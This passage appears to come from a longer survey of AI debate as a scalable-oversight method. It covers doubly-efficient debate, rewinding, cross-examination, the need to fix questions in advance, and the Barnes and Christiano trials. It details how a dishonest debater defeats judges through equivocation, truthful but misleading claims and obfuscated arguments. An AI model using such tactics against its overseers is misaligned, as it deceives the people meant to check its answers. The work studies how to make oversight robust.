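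*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea with a single prover. The verifier saves the model's state after the model has computed its transcript, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about another, so each answer is independent of the other questions. The computation must be robust, as in the protocols of Chen and colleagues, but the method needs neither a truthful opponent nor cryptography. In a test with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls, the verifier made a median of about 76. The oracle was the digit classifier that served as judge in the 2018 debate experiment, so the test measured the protocol's efficiency and involved no human judgement.

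Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a cheating prover has storage that the verifier does not rewind. Cross-examination has the same weakness. If Alice's copies can all write to a shared file, they are not independent, and the definition no longer applies to them.

### When raters disagree

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear. The main theorem of doubly-efficient debate therefore lets O answer at random. Each question has some probability of a "yes", and each time it is asked, the answer is drawn independently, so M^O(x) is random too. The theorem covers procedures that end in "yes" with probability above 2/3 when x belongs to the language and below 1/3 when it does not. If a meta-analysis would come out "yes" about half the time, depending on which raters answered, it has no correct answer in this sense and the theorem does not apply.

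Alice now has to state the probability of a "yes" at each step, rather than just record an answer, because both answers may be possible. She might say, for example, that a person would find a clear flaw in study 212 with probability 3/4. The debaters then have to draw an answer together with those odds. If Alice drew it alone, she could state the right probability and still pick the outcome she wanted every time.

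Instead, a copy of each debater chooses a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is at most 0.75, the transcript records a flaw. Suppose Alice's copy picks 0.3 and Bob's picks 0.55, for a sum of 0.85. The transcript then records no flaw, and the study stays in. If Alice's copy had known Bob's number, it could have picked 0.1, for a sum of 0.65, and got the study excluded. The result is fair as long as at least one copy chooses at random and neither knows the other's number.

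The debate goes through the whole run of M in this way, and Bob can stop it at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. If he stops it at study 212, the verifier asks many raters whether the study has a clear flaw. If the fraction who say yes is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins the entire debate. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

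### Limiting the effect of small lies

No sample of raters is perfectly accurate, so Alice can always tell small lies without being caught. In a run with many judgements, she could shift every probability slightly in her favour, and changes of about 1/T in each of T judgements can add up to reverse the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such procedures with a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast a result can change. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

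|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

The right-hand side is K times the difference between the two oracles on the question z where they differ most. So if K is 3 and no probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the chance that M ends in "yes" shifts by at most three points.

A plan that asks one question and returns the answer has a K of 1. A majority vote over 101 questions, each with a 75% chance of a "yes", has a K of about 2.9. K can be much larger when M accepts a contract of 100 passages only if a reader approves every passage. If the reader approves each passage with probability 99.9%, the contract passes 90.5% of the time. Raising each probability by 0.1 percentage points, to 100%, raises the pass rate by 9.5 points, so K is at least 95.

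The condition differs from the robustness that Chen and colleagues require, which protects against a few completely wrong answers. A low K protects against slight errors in all the answers at once, but a single large error can still decide the outcome, and Bob has to catch it.

For a K-Lipschitz procedure, each honest debater needs time O(K²T log T), and the verifier needs time O(K² + l log T) and asks the oracle O(K²) questions. The number of questions does not depend on T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this is a substantial saving only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

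If x belongs to the language and Alice is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at least 3/5. If x does not belong and Bob is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at most 2/5. The second bound starts from the 1/3 chance that M ends in "yes". Alice's undetected small lies add at most 1/150, large lies that Bob or the raters miss add at most 1/25, and the chance that Bob stops the debate by mistake adds at most 1/50, for a total of 2/5. A single debate is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss. By a standard approximation, the majority verdict of about 130 debates would be wrong at most 1% of the time.

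### How large the constant is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the number of human judgements as constant, meaning that it does not grow with the length of the task. In their protocol, the verifier sets d to 150K, rounded up, and takes 192 · d² · ln 100 samples. If K is 1, d is 150 and the verifier needs about 20 million judgements of a single question. Alice loses if the raters' verdict differs from her stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, which is about a sixth of a percentage point when d is 150.

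The table applies the same formulas to the three examples above.

| Procedure | K | Error at which Alice loses, in percentage points | Judgements if Bob stops the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 1 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| Majority over 101 questions | 2.9 | 0.06 | 170 million |
| Contract with 100 passages, all of which must pass | 95 | 0.002 | 180 billion |

These figures are calculated from the constants in the published proof, which were not chosen to be small. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would alone reduce 20 million to about 3.3 million, and a more careful proof might reduce it much further. But the constants still matter for tasks of ordinary size. Running M once, with people answering every question, takes at most T judgements and gives the right result at least two thirds of the time. With the published constants and a K of 1, debate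 saves human effort only when M needs more than 20 million judgements, so for the contract in the last row it would take less effort for a person to read the 100 passages.

Developers would presumably use far fewer raters and accept larger errors, but changing the sample size alone would not work. With 100 raters and the published tolerance for a K of 1, exactly 75 would have to see a flaw in study 212 for Alice to win. Even if the true probability were 3/4, this would happen only about 9% of the time. A wider tolerance would fix this but would also let Alice tell larger lies at every step, so the proof would no longer give the 3/5 and 2/5 bounds.

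The proof similarly requires an honest Alice's probabilities to be within 1/(8d) of the truth, or a twelfth of a percentage point when K is 1. She achieves this by sampling O herself, about 60 million times per step in a run of 10,000 steps. For a real model, these samples would be predictions of human answers, and repeating a prediction does not correct a bias in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems know more about human judgement than they do. They leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

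*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* verifies the theorem's main logic by proving the protocol correct in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean version uses somewhat different constants, measures time by counting only questions to the oracle, and replaces the copies' random numbers with an outside source of randomness. It also needs the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, whereas the paper requires it for every input. This helps in practice because a plan may be stable for the caffeine literature but fragile for other research. Someone still has to establish the value of K for an actual plan, because the verified proof doesn't supply it.

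### When the debater proposes the plan

So far, the researcher has written the plan, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a researcher who only asks whether caffeine improves learning and leaves the plan to Alice. Alice proposes a plan, justifies each step and carries it out. Her plan and its justification serve as a witness w, like the divisor that shows a number is not prime. M becomes a more general instruction to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then execute the plan. Alice now claims that M^O(x, w) = 1, and the debate continues as before. Bob can challenge a step in the execution or the justification. For example, he might say that people would not find the six-week minimum clearly correct.

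The guarantees and the resources the verifier needs are essentially the same as before. However, the time limit for an honest Alice applies only once she has a witness, so the theorem does not limit how long she may need to find a good plan.

Letting Alice choose also changes the question, because the correct answer is now "yes" if any plan that people would approve at every step ends in "yes". Suppose reviewers would approve a minimum of either six or ten weeks, but only the ten-week plan shows a benefit. Alice can propose ten weeks and win honestly. Bob can't answer with the six-week plan, because the protocol only lets him find errors in hers. Li and colleagues mention a similar danger in automated social science, where an AI system could compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report the most surprising one. M can guard against this by including a further check, such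 as whether other reasonable plans would give the same result, but someone has to think of including it.

### The argument has to be written out

All these protocols require a complete argument that people could check step by step, given enough time. They spare people the work of checking it, but Alice still has to produce it and Bob still has to go through it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a key limitation. Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as a method that is meant for debaters with limited computing power and solves a narrower class of problems than the original proposal.

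"Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" argues that any AI reasoning should have a version that people can check, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations. By the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption about computers, either can simulate the other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. But a polynomial increase can still be far too large. If the checkable version squares the number of steps, an AI system's million steps become a trillion.

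The post gives a more specific reason to expect such gaps. A model may answer a question in a few steps using a rule of thumb learned from its entire training data. Justifying the rule to a person might require evidence on the scale of that data. A radiology model, for example, might recognise a tumour from a pattern it has seen in millions of scans, and no short list of steps would show a doctor that the pattern is reliable.

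The natural remedy is for Alice to write the short version and expand only the steps that Bob disputes. But then Bob has to know which step to dispute without seeing the full expansion, and Alice may be able to construct arguments in which neither of them can find the faulty step.

### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A transcript can be far too long for a person to read. In "Debate is efficient with your time", Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how little of it the judge needs to see. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function f as the smallest number of bits from the input and transcript together that a verifier must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

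If a circuit of s gates computes f, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, because Bob can name a faulty gate for the judge to check. The same method can reduce the number of bits needed in other debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out every step of the judge's computation, Bob names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to show that any problem polynomial-length debates can settle requires only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input.

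The judge can't do much better. If it reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, it can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all the values those bits could take. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

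Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries for an input of a million bits at around 20, however complex the problem. A problem that depends on the whole input needs at least 20, and harder problems may need a few times as many. For a debate whose judge needs a circuit of n² gates, or 10¹² in this case, their method takes 43 queries, which is still very little to read.

This result assumes more than the theorems about M and O. Everyone knows the function f and the circuit whose gates Alice writes out, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The model includes no human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of human judgement on the number of queries as an open problem. Reading a bit of transcript can also take much less work than making a judgement. Three bits are enough to check a logic gate, but someone has to read study 212 to decide whether it has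 a clear flaw.

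## What must be fixed before the debate starts

The theorems require five things to be fixed before the debate starts: the input, the question, the source of judgement, the rule that turns answers to smaller questions into an answer to the larger one and, for guarantees that hold only on average, the distribution from which the questions come. During the debate, Alice and Bob can still choose their answers, the counts for each half of a range, the steps they challenge and sometimes the plan for a whole meta-analysis. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues all start with the first four things fixed. Both debaters and the verifier have the oracle O, the input x and the code of the procedure M, which includes the rule for combining answers, before Alice claims that M ends in "yes".

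### The order of the quantifiers

The definitions of completeness and soundness show why these things must be fixed before the debate starts. Here L is the language, V is the verifier, A and B are the honest provers, and A′ and B′ are provers who may do anything. Completeness must hold for every x in L and every B′ that debates A, and soundness must hold for every x outside L and every A′ that debates B.

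In statements like these, each item can depend on the items before it but not on those after it. L and O come first. V, A and B come next, because a designer can tailor them to the problem, and x follows them. The dishonest debater comes last, so the guarantee covers even a liar who has studied everything else. A′ can be any strategy, but Alice's choice of it cannot change anything fixed earlier, including whether x is in L.

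If the language were chosen after the debate, the guarantee would be worthless, because for any debate, however dishonest, someone could find a question that the winner had answered correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also state the guarantee in terms of games. For a given verifier V, each input x defines a different zero-sum game, in which Alice's payoff is the probability that V accepts. Until V, x and the oracle O are fixed, the strategies have no payoffs, so there is no optimal play for training to aim at.

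### What a liar gains from each gap

Suppose a supermarket wants to put a painkiller on open shelves and asks whether the drug is safe. It harms almost nobody who takes it as the label directs, but twice that dose damages the liver. Alice argues that the drug is safe.

The drug comes in tablets of 250 and 500 milligrams. If nobody has said which tablet is the input, Alice can answer reports of liver damage by saying she means the smaller one. When Bob objects that customers take several of the smaller tablets because one does not stop the pain, she can reply that a single 500-milligram tablet does stop it. Each reply is true of one tablet, but Alice cannot answer both objections for the same tablet.

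The input must be fixed before the debate starts, but the judge does not have to read all of it. Irving and colleagues allow inputs as large as the entire internet, with the debaters revealing small parts as they go. The parts they reveal must be genuine, and debaters cannot usefully argue about a fact that stays hidden, such as how a coin landed.

The question is open if "safe" can mean either harmless at the label dose or harmless at any dose customers are likely to take. Suppose Alice argues that the drug is safe, and that safe drugs can go on open shelves. She can use the label-dose meaning if Bob attacks the first claim and the likely-dose meaning if he attacks the second. This lets her defend whichever claim he picks, although no single meaning of "safe" makes both true. Making her choose one meaning at the start would stop this, but she would choose the label-dose meaning, and the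 debate would then answer a different question from the supermarket's.

At some point M has to ask people whether a side effect is serious. If M does not specify which people, Alice can dismiss a panel that answers "yes" and call for another. If each panel has a 20% chance of wrongly answering "no", the chance that at least one of five does is 67%.

If the rule for combining answers isn't fixed in advance, Alice benefits even if she never lies. Suppose eight of the drug's ten trials found no liver damage and two found some. The drug passes if most trials have to be clean and fails if all of them do. Alice can report all ten results truthfully and then argue for the majority rule. Bob is supposed to find a false answer, but all of hers are true.

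The distribution of questions matters only for guarantees that hold on average, not for theorems that hold for every question. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's smaller claims instead of picking one to dispute. With enough computing power, he can limit her rewards in proportion to the probability that her answer to the original question is correct. If Alice always answers a given question the same way, she is either right or wrong about it, so a probability between 0 and 1 makes sense only over a range of questions. For example, she might tell everyone that they can take the painkiller, which is wrong for people with liver disease. If they make up 1% of the supermarket's customers and 60% of the patients on a hospital ward, she is right 99% of the time in the supermarket and 40% of the time on the ward. If the distribution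 were not fixed in advance, she could build a good record on customers and cite it on the ward.

### Fixed, precise and formal

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, earlier interactive-proof methods apply only to tasks with "mathematically precise definitions". Their example is a task where the verifier has the code of an algorithm that checks solutions. This phrase conflates three requirements. A claim is fixed if its meaning stays the same whatever the debaters do. It is precise if it has one correct answer for every input. It is formal if someone has written it in a form a machine can process, such as a logical formula or a program.

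A claim can meet some of these demands without the others. "Most of the three pharmacists on this list, voting separately tomorrow, will call the drug safe" is fixed and precise but not formal, because nobody can write the pharmacists' judgement as a formula. "Keep away from small children" is fixed but imprecise, because there is no definite answer to whether an eight-year-old counts as small. Alice's claim that a dose is safe can rest on a formal, precise program that calculates safe doses from body weight, but the claim isn't fixed if she can switch to a different program during the debate.

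The theorems all require a fixed claim, but they differ in the other two demands.

| Theorem | What has to be precise | What has to be formal |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, IP = PSPACE | The answer for every input | The whole claim, as a formula |
| One prover with an oracle, for robust computations (Chen and colleagues) | Every answer from the oracle | The circuit that produces the questions and combines the answers |
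| Two provers, DEBATE = PSPACE | The answer for every input | The judge's algorithm, apart from any questions it asks an oracle |
| Doubly-efficient debate, O always gives the same answer | Every answer from O | The procedure M |
| Doubly-efficient debate, O answers at random | The probability of each answer, and a clear majority for the final result | The procedure M |

Single judgements therefore don't have to be precise. Raters may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, as long as the probability of each answer stays the same and M as a whole reaches one verdict clearly more often than the other.

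The proofs treat M as a program, but M can be written in ordinary language, like the caffeine plan, as long as the text always determines the next step and each oracle query. M can leave the meaning of "clear flaw" to the raters, but it must specify the wording of the question. Otherwise, Alice could often get the answer she wants by choosing between "Is anything wrong with this study?" and "Does this study have a flaw that makes it worthless?"

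### How debaters used vague words

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates in which people who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before judges who did not, with one debater defending a wrong answer. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, and that stays the same. The debater switched between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which part of the argument was challenged.

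Barnes and colleagues describe the general form of this tactic. A dishonest debater claims X and says that X implies Y. In one sense X is true but does not imply Y, and in another it implies Y but is false. This would do little harm if the opponent could ask which sense the debater meant. But the rules limited an argument to 250 characters, and even "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable readings, depending on whether it referred to volume or weight, and to water or air. The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

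The researchers had introduced stricter formats to stop debaters from dodging questions, in which the debaters picked one claim and devoted the next round to it. This made the ambiguity a bigger problem, because a short claim taken out of its argument loses the context that made its meaning clear.

A debater can use the trick even when counting primes. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the second claim is true, because 5 and 7 are prime, but the range overlaps with the lower half and the debater has counted 5 twice. If the range starts after 5, the second claim is false, because the only prime in the upper half is 7. The theorem's debate about primes avoids this ambiguity because its rules define the halves.

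Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for these trials, and the team kept changing the rules as it went. The trials show that a clever person can use ambiguity to mislead attentive judges, but they don't establish how often this would work for a trained model. While building dishonest arguments, the researchers also discovered that some of their own questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer.

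### From "true" to "better"

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a further difficulty with asking judges whether a claim is true. Its example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is unclear whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. Barnes and Christiano therefore had judges decide which of two answers to a question was better. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, "France has no king" is a better answer than either "yes" or "no", and the judge can say so without a theory of truth.

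The change removes one ambiguity, but "better" also needs a fixed meaning, because the theorems' language is now the set of all triples of a question and two answers in which the first answer is better. The earlier rules asked whether adding an objection to a claim made the claim "more accurate and helpful". Accuracy and helpfulness can conflict, for example when a rough figure is more useful to a reader than an exact one with ten qualifications. Debaters who don't know which takes priority can each argue for the one that suits them.

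The judge's comparisons must also be consistent with one another. Irving and colleagues note that if the judge can rank any two holiday destinations, two rounds are enough to find the best one, because the second debater can answer any worse choice with a better one. But if the judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Crete and Crete to Alaska, no destination is the best, and whoever answers second can always win. Some pairs may not be comparable. In that case, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater for saying so, but only if the debater can defend the claim against the opponent.

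Barnes and Christiano's second repair addressed dishonest debaters who sometimes made claims that were all true but together suggested a wrong conclusion, like Alice's ten truthful trial results. The new rules let the honest debater also dispute which main answer is "better", given the answers in that round. Bob can then challenge Alice even when every smaller answer is true. But the judge no longer combines the answers by a rule that everyone knew beforehand, and has to decide during the debate how they fit together.

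### Fixing a meaning by cross-examination

Barnes's first idea for dealing with ambiguity was to have debaters list, at the start, every claim they might use. She told Filan that this was unworkable, because nobody can list everything they might need to say to an opponent who is looking for gaps. The team instead settled on the rule that a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it. Cross-examination enforces this rule by questioning a copy of the debater saved at that moment, whose answers can't depend on which part of the argument is now under attack.

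In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a saved copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge. Barnes and colleagues hope that if a copy refuses to answer clearly, the honest debater could rephrase the question and quote the evasions, but they acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may defeat the method.

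The same idea explains why cross-examination extends debate between unlimited provers from PSPACE to NEXP. When a computation's memory is too large for the judge to read, Alice can describe its state at the halfway point only roughly, and her description fits an enormous number of exact states. Some of these may fit her account of the first half and others her account of the second, but if none fits both, Bob can't say which half is wrong. With saved copies of Alice, he can ask about a single bit of the memory at a single step, and the answer the copies give more than half the time counts as her commitment. Bob can therefore narrow the dispute to one step as if Alice had written out every state, and the judge compares only the few bits that this step uses. The argument assumes that Bob can predict the copies' answers, which Barnes and colleagues justify by making both debaters copies of the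 same model.

In this proof, everyone knows from the start how the computation begins and what rule it follows at each step. Cross-examination only holds Alice to one account of how the computation ran, and similarly to one meaning for each word. If the supermarket asks whether the painkiller can go on open shelves, and Alice's copies all say that "safe" means safe at the label dose, Bob can win by attacking her claim that safe drugs can go on open shelves. But if the supermarket asks only "Is this painkiller safe?", the same answer may win her the debate, because she has used one meaning throughout and Bob has no further step to attack.

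Cross-examination can replace a list of definitions for the debaters' own statements, but not for the question they are debating. In the discussion below the post by Barnes and colleagues, a commenter who writes as one of the team makes the same distinction. The commenter is fairly comfortable defining the debaters' questions by what their authors would have said, but less sure about the original question. Its meaning would have to come from the person who asked it, and it is unclear whether that meaning could include things the person did not know at the time.

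In their trials, Barnes and Christiano appointed a "question-definer" to give binding answers about what the original question, a physics puzzle, meant. This person saw the debaters' queries about the wording but not the debate itself or the puzzle's answer, and knew no more physics than the judges. The question-definer could read other puzzles from the same set to learn what simplifications they usually made. This fixes the question as the theorems require, without anyone writing a full definition beforehand, because the rulings do not depend on which debater would benefit. A supermarket manager could do the same job for the painkiller, provided the manager has a settled view of what the shop needs to know.

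Cross-examination also creates a training problem, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates can't coordinate secretly and lose if they make different moves. They suspect that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge. The guarantees of doubly-efficient debate don't require an equilibrium, because the honest debater has a strategy that works against every opponent. But that strategy is to carry out M, so M must be fixed before the debate starts.

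### Can debaters settle the definition themselves?

Leaving "safe" to be defined during the debate is a problem, even though people often work out what they mean as they argue. If Alice proposed that it means safe at the label dose and Bob proposed that it means safe at any likely dose, it is unclear what the judge would use to choose between the two definitions.

A definition can be chosen during the debate if the test for definitions is fixed before it starts. The judge could ask, for example, which definition serves the supermarket's purpose. If that purpose is settled, the dispute over the definition is an ordinary debate with a fixed question. The witness protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has this structure, since Alice proposes a plan, including any definitions it needs, and M fixes how to check it.

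The judge still needs some standard for telling good definitions from bad ones, even if the rule is to accept any definition on which the debaters agree. Barnes and colleagues give judges a similar rule, which is to treat a claim as true if both debaters accept it. Under such a rule, Bob has a reason to object to a bad definition only if he expects the judge to side with him, and that requires the judge to have a standard.

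Without such a standard, the judge can only go by which debater argued more persuasively. Completeness and soundness can still hold, but they become trivial. Suppose the judge's reactions are predictable and the debaters take turns up to a limit. However arbitrary those reactions are, one debater can force a win, as in any finite game with alternating moves, no chance and no draws. Let L be the set of drugs for which that debater is Alice. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the debate decides L perfectly, with c = 1 and s = 0. But membership in L means only that Alice can win. The same guarantee would hold for a judge who always preferred the definition with longer words, so the supermarket would learn nothing from it about the drug's effect on the liver.

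Sometimes it is better to drop the disputed word. Another commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues gives the example of whether viruses are alive, which people have handled by describing what viruses do instead of insisting on a yes or no. The commenter points out that this doesn't work for a choice between two actions, because someone still has to choose even if the word "right" is too vague to help. The supermarket can replace "Is it safe?" with questions about doses and liver damage, and a debate may answer those well. But the supermarket still has to decide whether to stock the drug, and those answers don't determine how much harm to accept in exchange for easier access to pain relief.

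## Obfuscated arguments

Fixing the question, the input and the rule for combining answers stops Alice from changing her meaning halfway through, but Bob still has to find her mistake. He may know that her conclusion is false, and so that at least one of the smaller claims behind it is false, but have no practical way to tell which. Alice may not know either. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments *obfuscated* and found that people playing the dishonest side could often construct them.

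In their definition, both debaters know that an obfuscated argument's conclusion is wrong. Only a few of its steps are false, but it has so many steps that a search is unlikely to find a false one. Neither debater knows which steps are false, so Bob can truthfully say about any particular step only that it has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge cannot distrust all such arguments, because some honest ones look the same. A true conclusion may also need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can claim that the argument has a flaw somewhere. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one debater vouches for and the other disputes. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the obfuscated one.

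Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help. If Alice wins unless Bob identifies a false step, she can win with a false conclusion, and soundness fails. If she loses whenever Bob merely claims that some step is false, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument for a true conclusion, and completeness fails.

### The physics trials

The problem of obfuscated arguments emerged in the same trials as the iceberg debate. These trials began at OpenAI in 2019. Two people who understood a physics question debated it before a judge who did not, and only one debater had to be honest. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics.

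Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, because a small statistical edge for honesty would not have shown that the method was sound. They needed attentive judges who still found the problems hard, so they accepted only crowdworkers who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. But in early debates without a fixed structure, even clever, motivated people who spent about an hour on a debate did not judge reliably.

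The researchers fixed most of the failures by changing the rules. They added remedies for evasion and ambiguity, such as cross-examination, and made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. Without this last rule, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question until the debate ended in a draw. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains the lost points by winning, while a dishonest one loses points searching an honest argument without finding a mistake. The rule therefore works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

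Another change let debaters give probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers instead used a scoring rule that penalises confident errors heavily, so the honest figure scores better on average. They also let debaters make one answer conditional on another. A debater who knows that A and B cannot both be true can give A a 50% chance, and give B a 0% chance if A is true. Bob can then state exactly how much he knows about a flaw, but he still can't say where it is.

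In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Different pressures in the two pipes would seem to imply different distances. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the flaw.

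By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. In the recipe they published, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the wrong answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or can assume so many false claims that the wrong answer follows easily.

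Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater reached the answer, but an honest one may not either, because an expert may have relied on an intuition that the judge has no reason to trust. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can invalidate them, but this was also true of the honest arguments they wrote out. Two of these had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

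A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested debating whether an argument is obfuscated. Someone apparently on their team replied that an expert may find it hard to defend a suspicion that it is. For example, an expert who has worked through many physics problems may simply feel that one approach is messier than another. Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had no fix.

### A number that is easy to test and hard to split

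A mathematical example from the 2020 post illustrates the problem. Suppose the question is whether 323 is prime. A quick test shows that it is not, without finding a divisor. If 323 were prime, dividing 2³²² by 323 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 157, so 323 is composite. Calculating this remainder takes only eight squarings and two doublings, keeping just the remainder after each step. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, the same method takes about 2,000 squarings, which a computer does almost instantly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses the Miller–Rabin test for this example, which is a more reliable version of the same idea.

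Alice claims that 323 is prime. If it were not, it would have a divisor from 2 to 17, because 18 × 18 is greater than 323. She therefore divides the numbers from 2 to 17 into four intervals (2 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 13 and 14 to 17) and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these four claims is false, but the remainder of 157 does not show which one.

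With only 16 candidates, Bob can try them all and find that 17 divides 323. He can't do this for RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. Its smaller prime factor could be anywhere up to about 2¹⁰²⁴. If Bob could reliably tell which half of the candidates contained it, he could keep halving them and find the factor after 1,024 rounds. Refuting Alice is therefore as hard as factoring the number. No known algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

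Bob also needed enormous computing power in the debate about how many primes lie below a limit, but that question was itself hard. Here both debaters can answer the question in a moment, and all the difficulty comes from how Alice splits it up. She can split it this way without knowing the factors.

Bob can make his own case by presenting the test with a proof that it works. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate, just as he says about her intervals. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this reply to succeed, because the judge can see that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, it is probably correct, whereas failing to find a factor is little evidence that none exists. The danger is greater when Bob's honest argument is so long that mistakes in it could also go unnoticed, as mathematicians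 have missed mistakes in some proofs for years.

### What random picking achieves

If Bob cannot tell which claim is false, he can pick one at random. Suppose Alice splits each disputed claim into q parts, exactly one of which is false, and the debate has d rounds of splitting. Bob has a 1/q chance of picking the false part in each round, so he reaches the false claim at the end with probability 1/q^d. For 323, with four parts and two rounds, he has to pick the interval from 14 to 17 and then the number 17, so his chance is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16.

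| Parts per split (q) | Rounds (d) | Bob's chance of catching the lie | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 in 10³⁰⁸ | 5 × 10³⁰⁸ |

There are q^d final claims, so Bob does no better than if he picked one at random without any debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that developers would have to run q^d debates, on average, for Bob to catch the flaw once. With 1,000 final claims, Alice wins 99.9% of the debates in which she lies and 100% of those in which she tells the truth, so training would reward lying almost as much as honesty.

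Bob's chance of finding an error grows only in proportion to the number of errors. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short ranges but only estimate over long ones. Suppose Alice's count of primes is eight too high, and she divides the errors evenly between the halves each time she splits the range. Each time Bob picks a half at random, it contains about half of the remaining errors. After three rounds his range contains about one error, and after ten the chance that it contains any is less than 1%.

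These odds apply when every part must be true for the whole to be true, which Li and colleagues describe as a classic rule for combining claims in debate. Alice's conclusion then depends on every interval, but she can defend a false conclusion with a single false claim.

### Formal claims are not safe

"323 is prime" meets all the theorems' requirements for a claim. Its meaning is fixed, it has one correct answer, and a short program can check it. The same is true of every smaller claim that Alice makes, such as "no number from 10 to 13 divides 323". Stating a claim formally therefore does not prevent obfuscation. If developers managed to turn a vague question into an exact one, Alice could no longer switch between meanings, but they might still be unable to expose her lie.

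Cross-examination doesn't help either. It catches a debater whose copies give conflicting accounts, but Alice's copies would all say that no interval contains a divisor. She has already committed to a complete argument, and her copies can't reveal a factor that she doesn't know.

Barnes and Christiano show that someone can build such an argument for any false claim in formal logic, provided there are suitable statements that neither debater can settle. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that could equally well be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, her assertion of "A" is false, but "if A, then F" is true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true.

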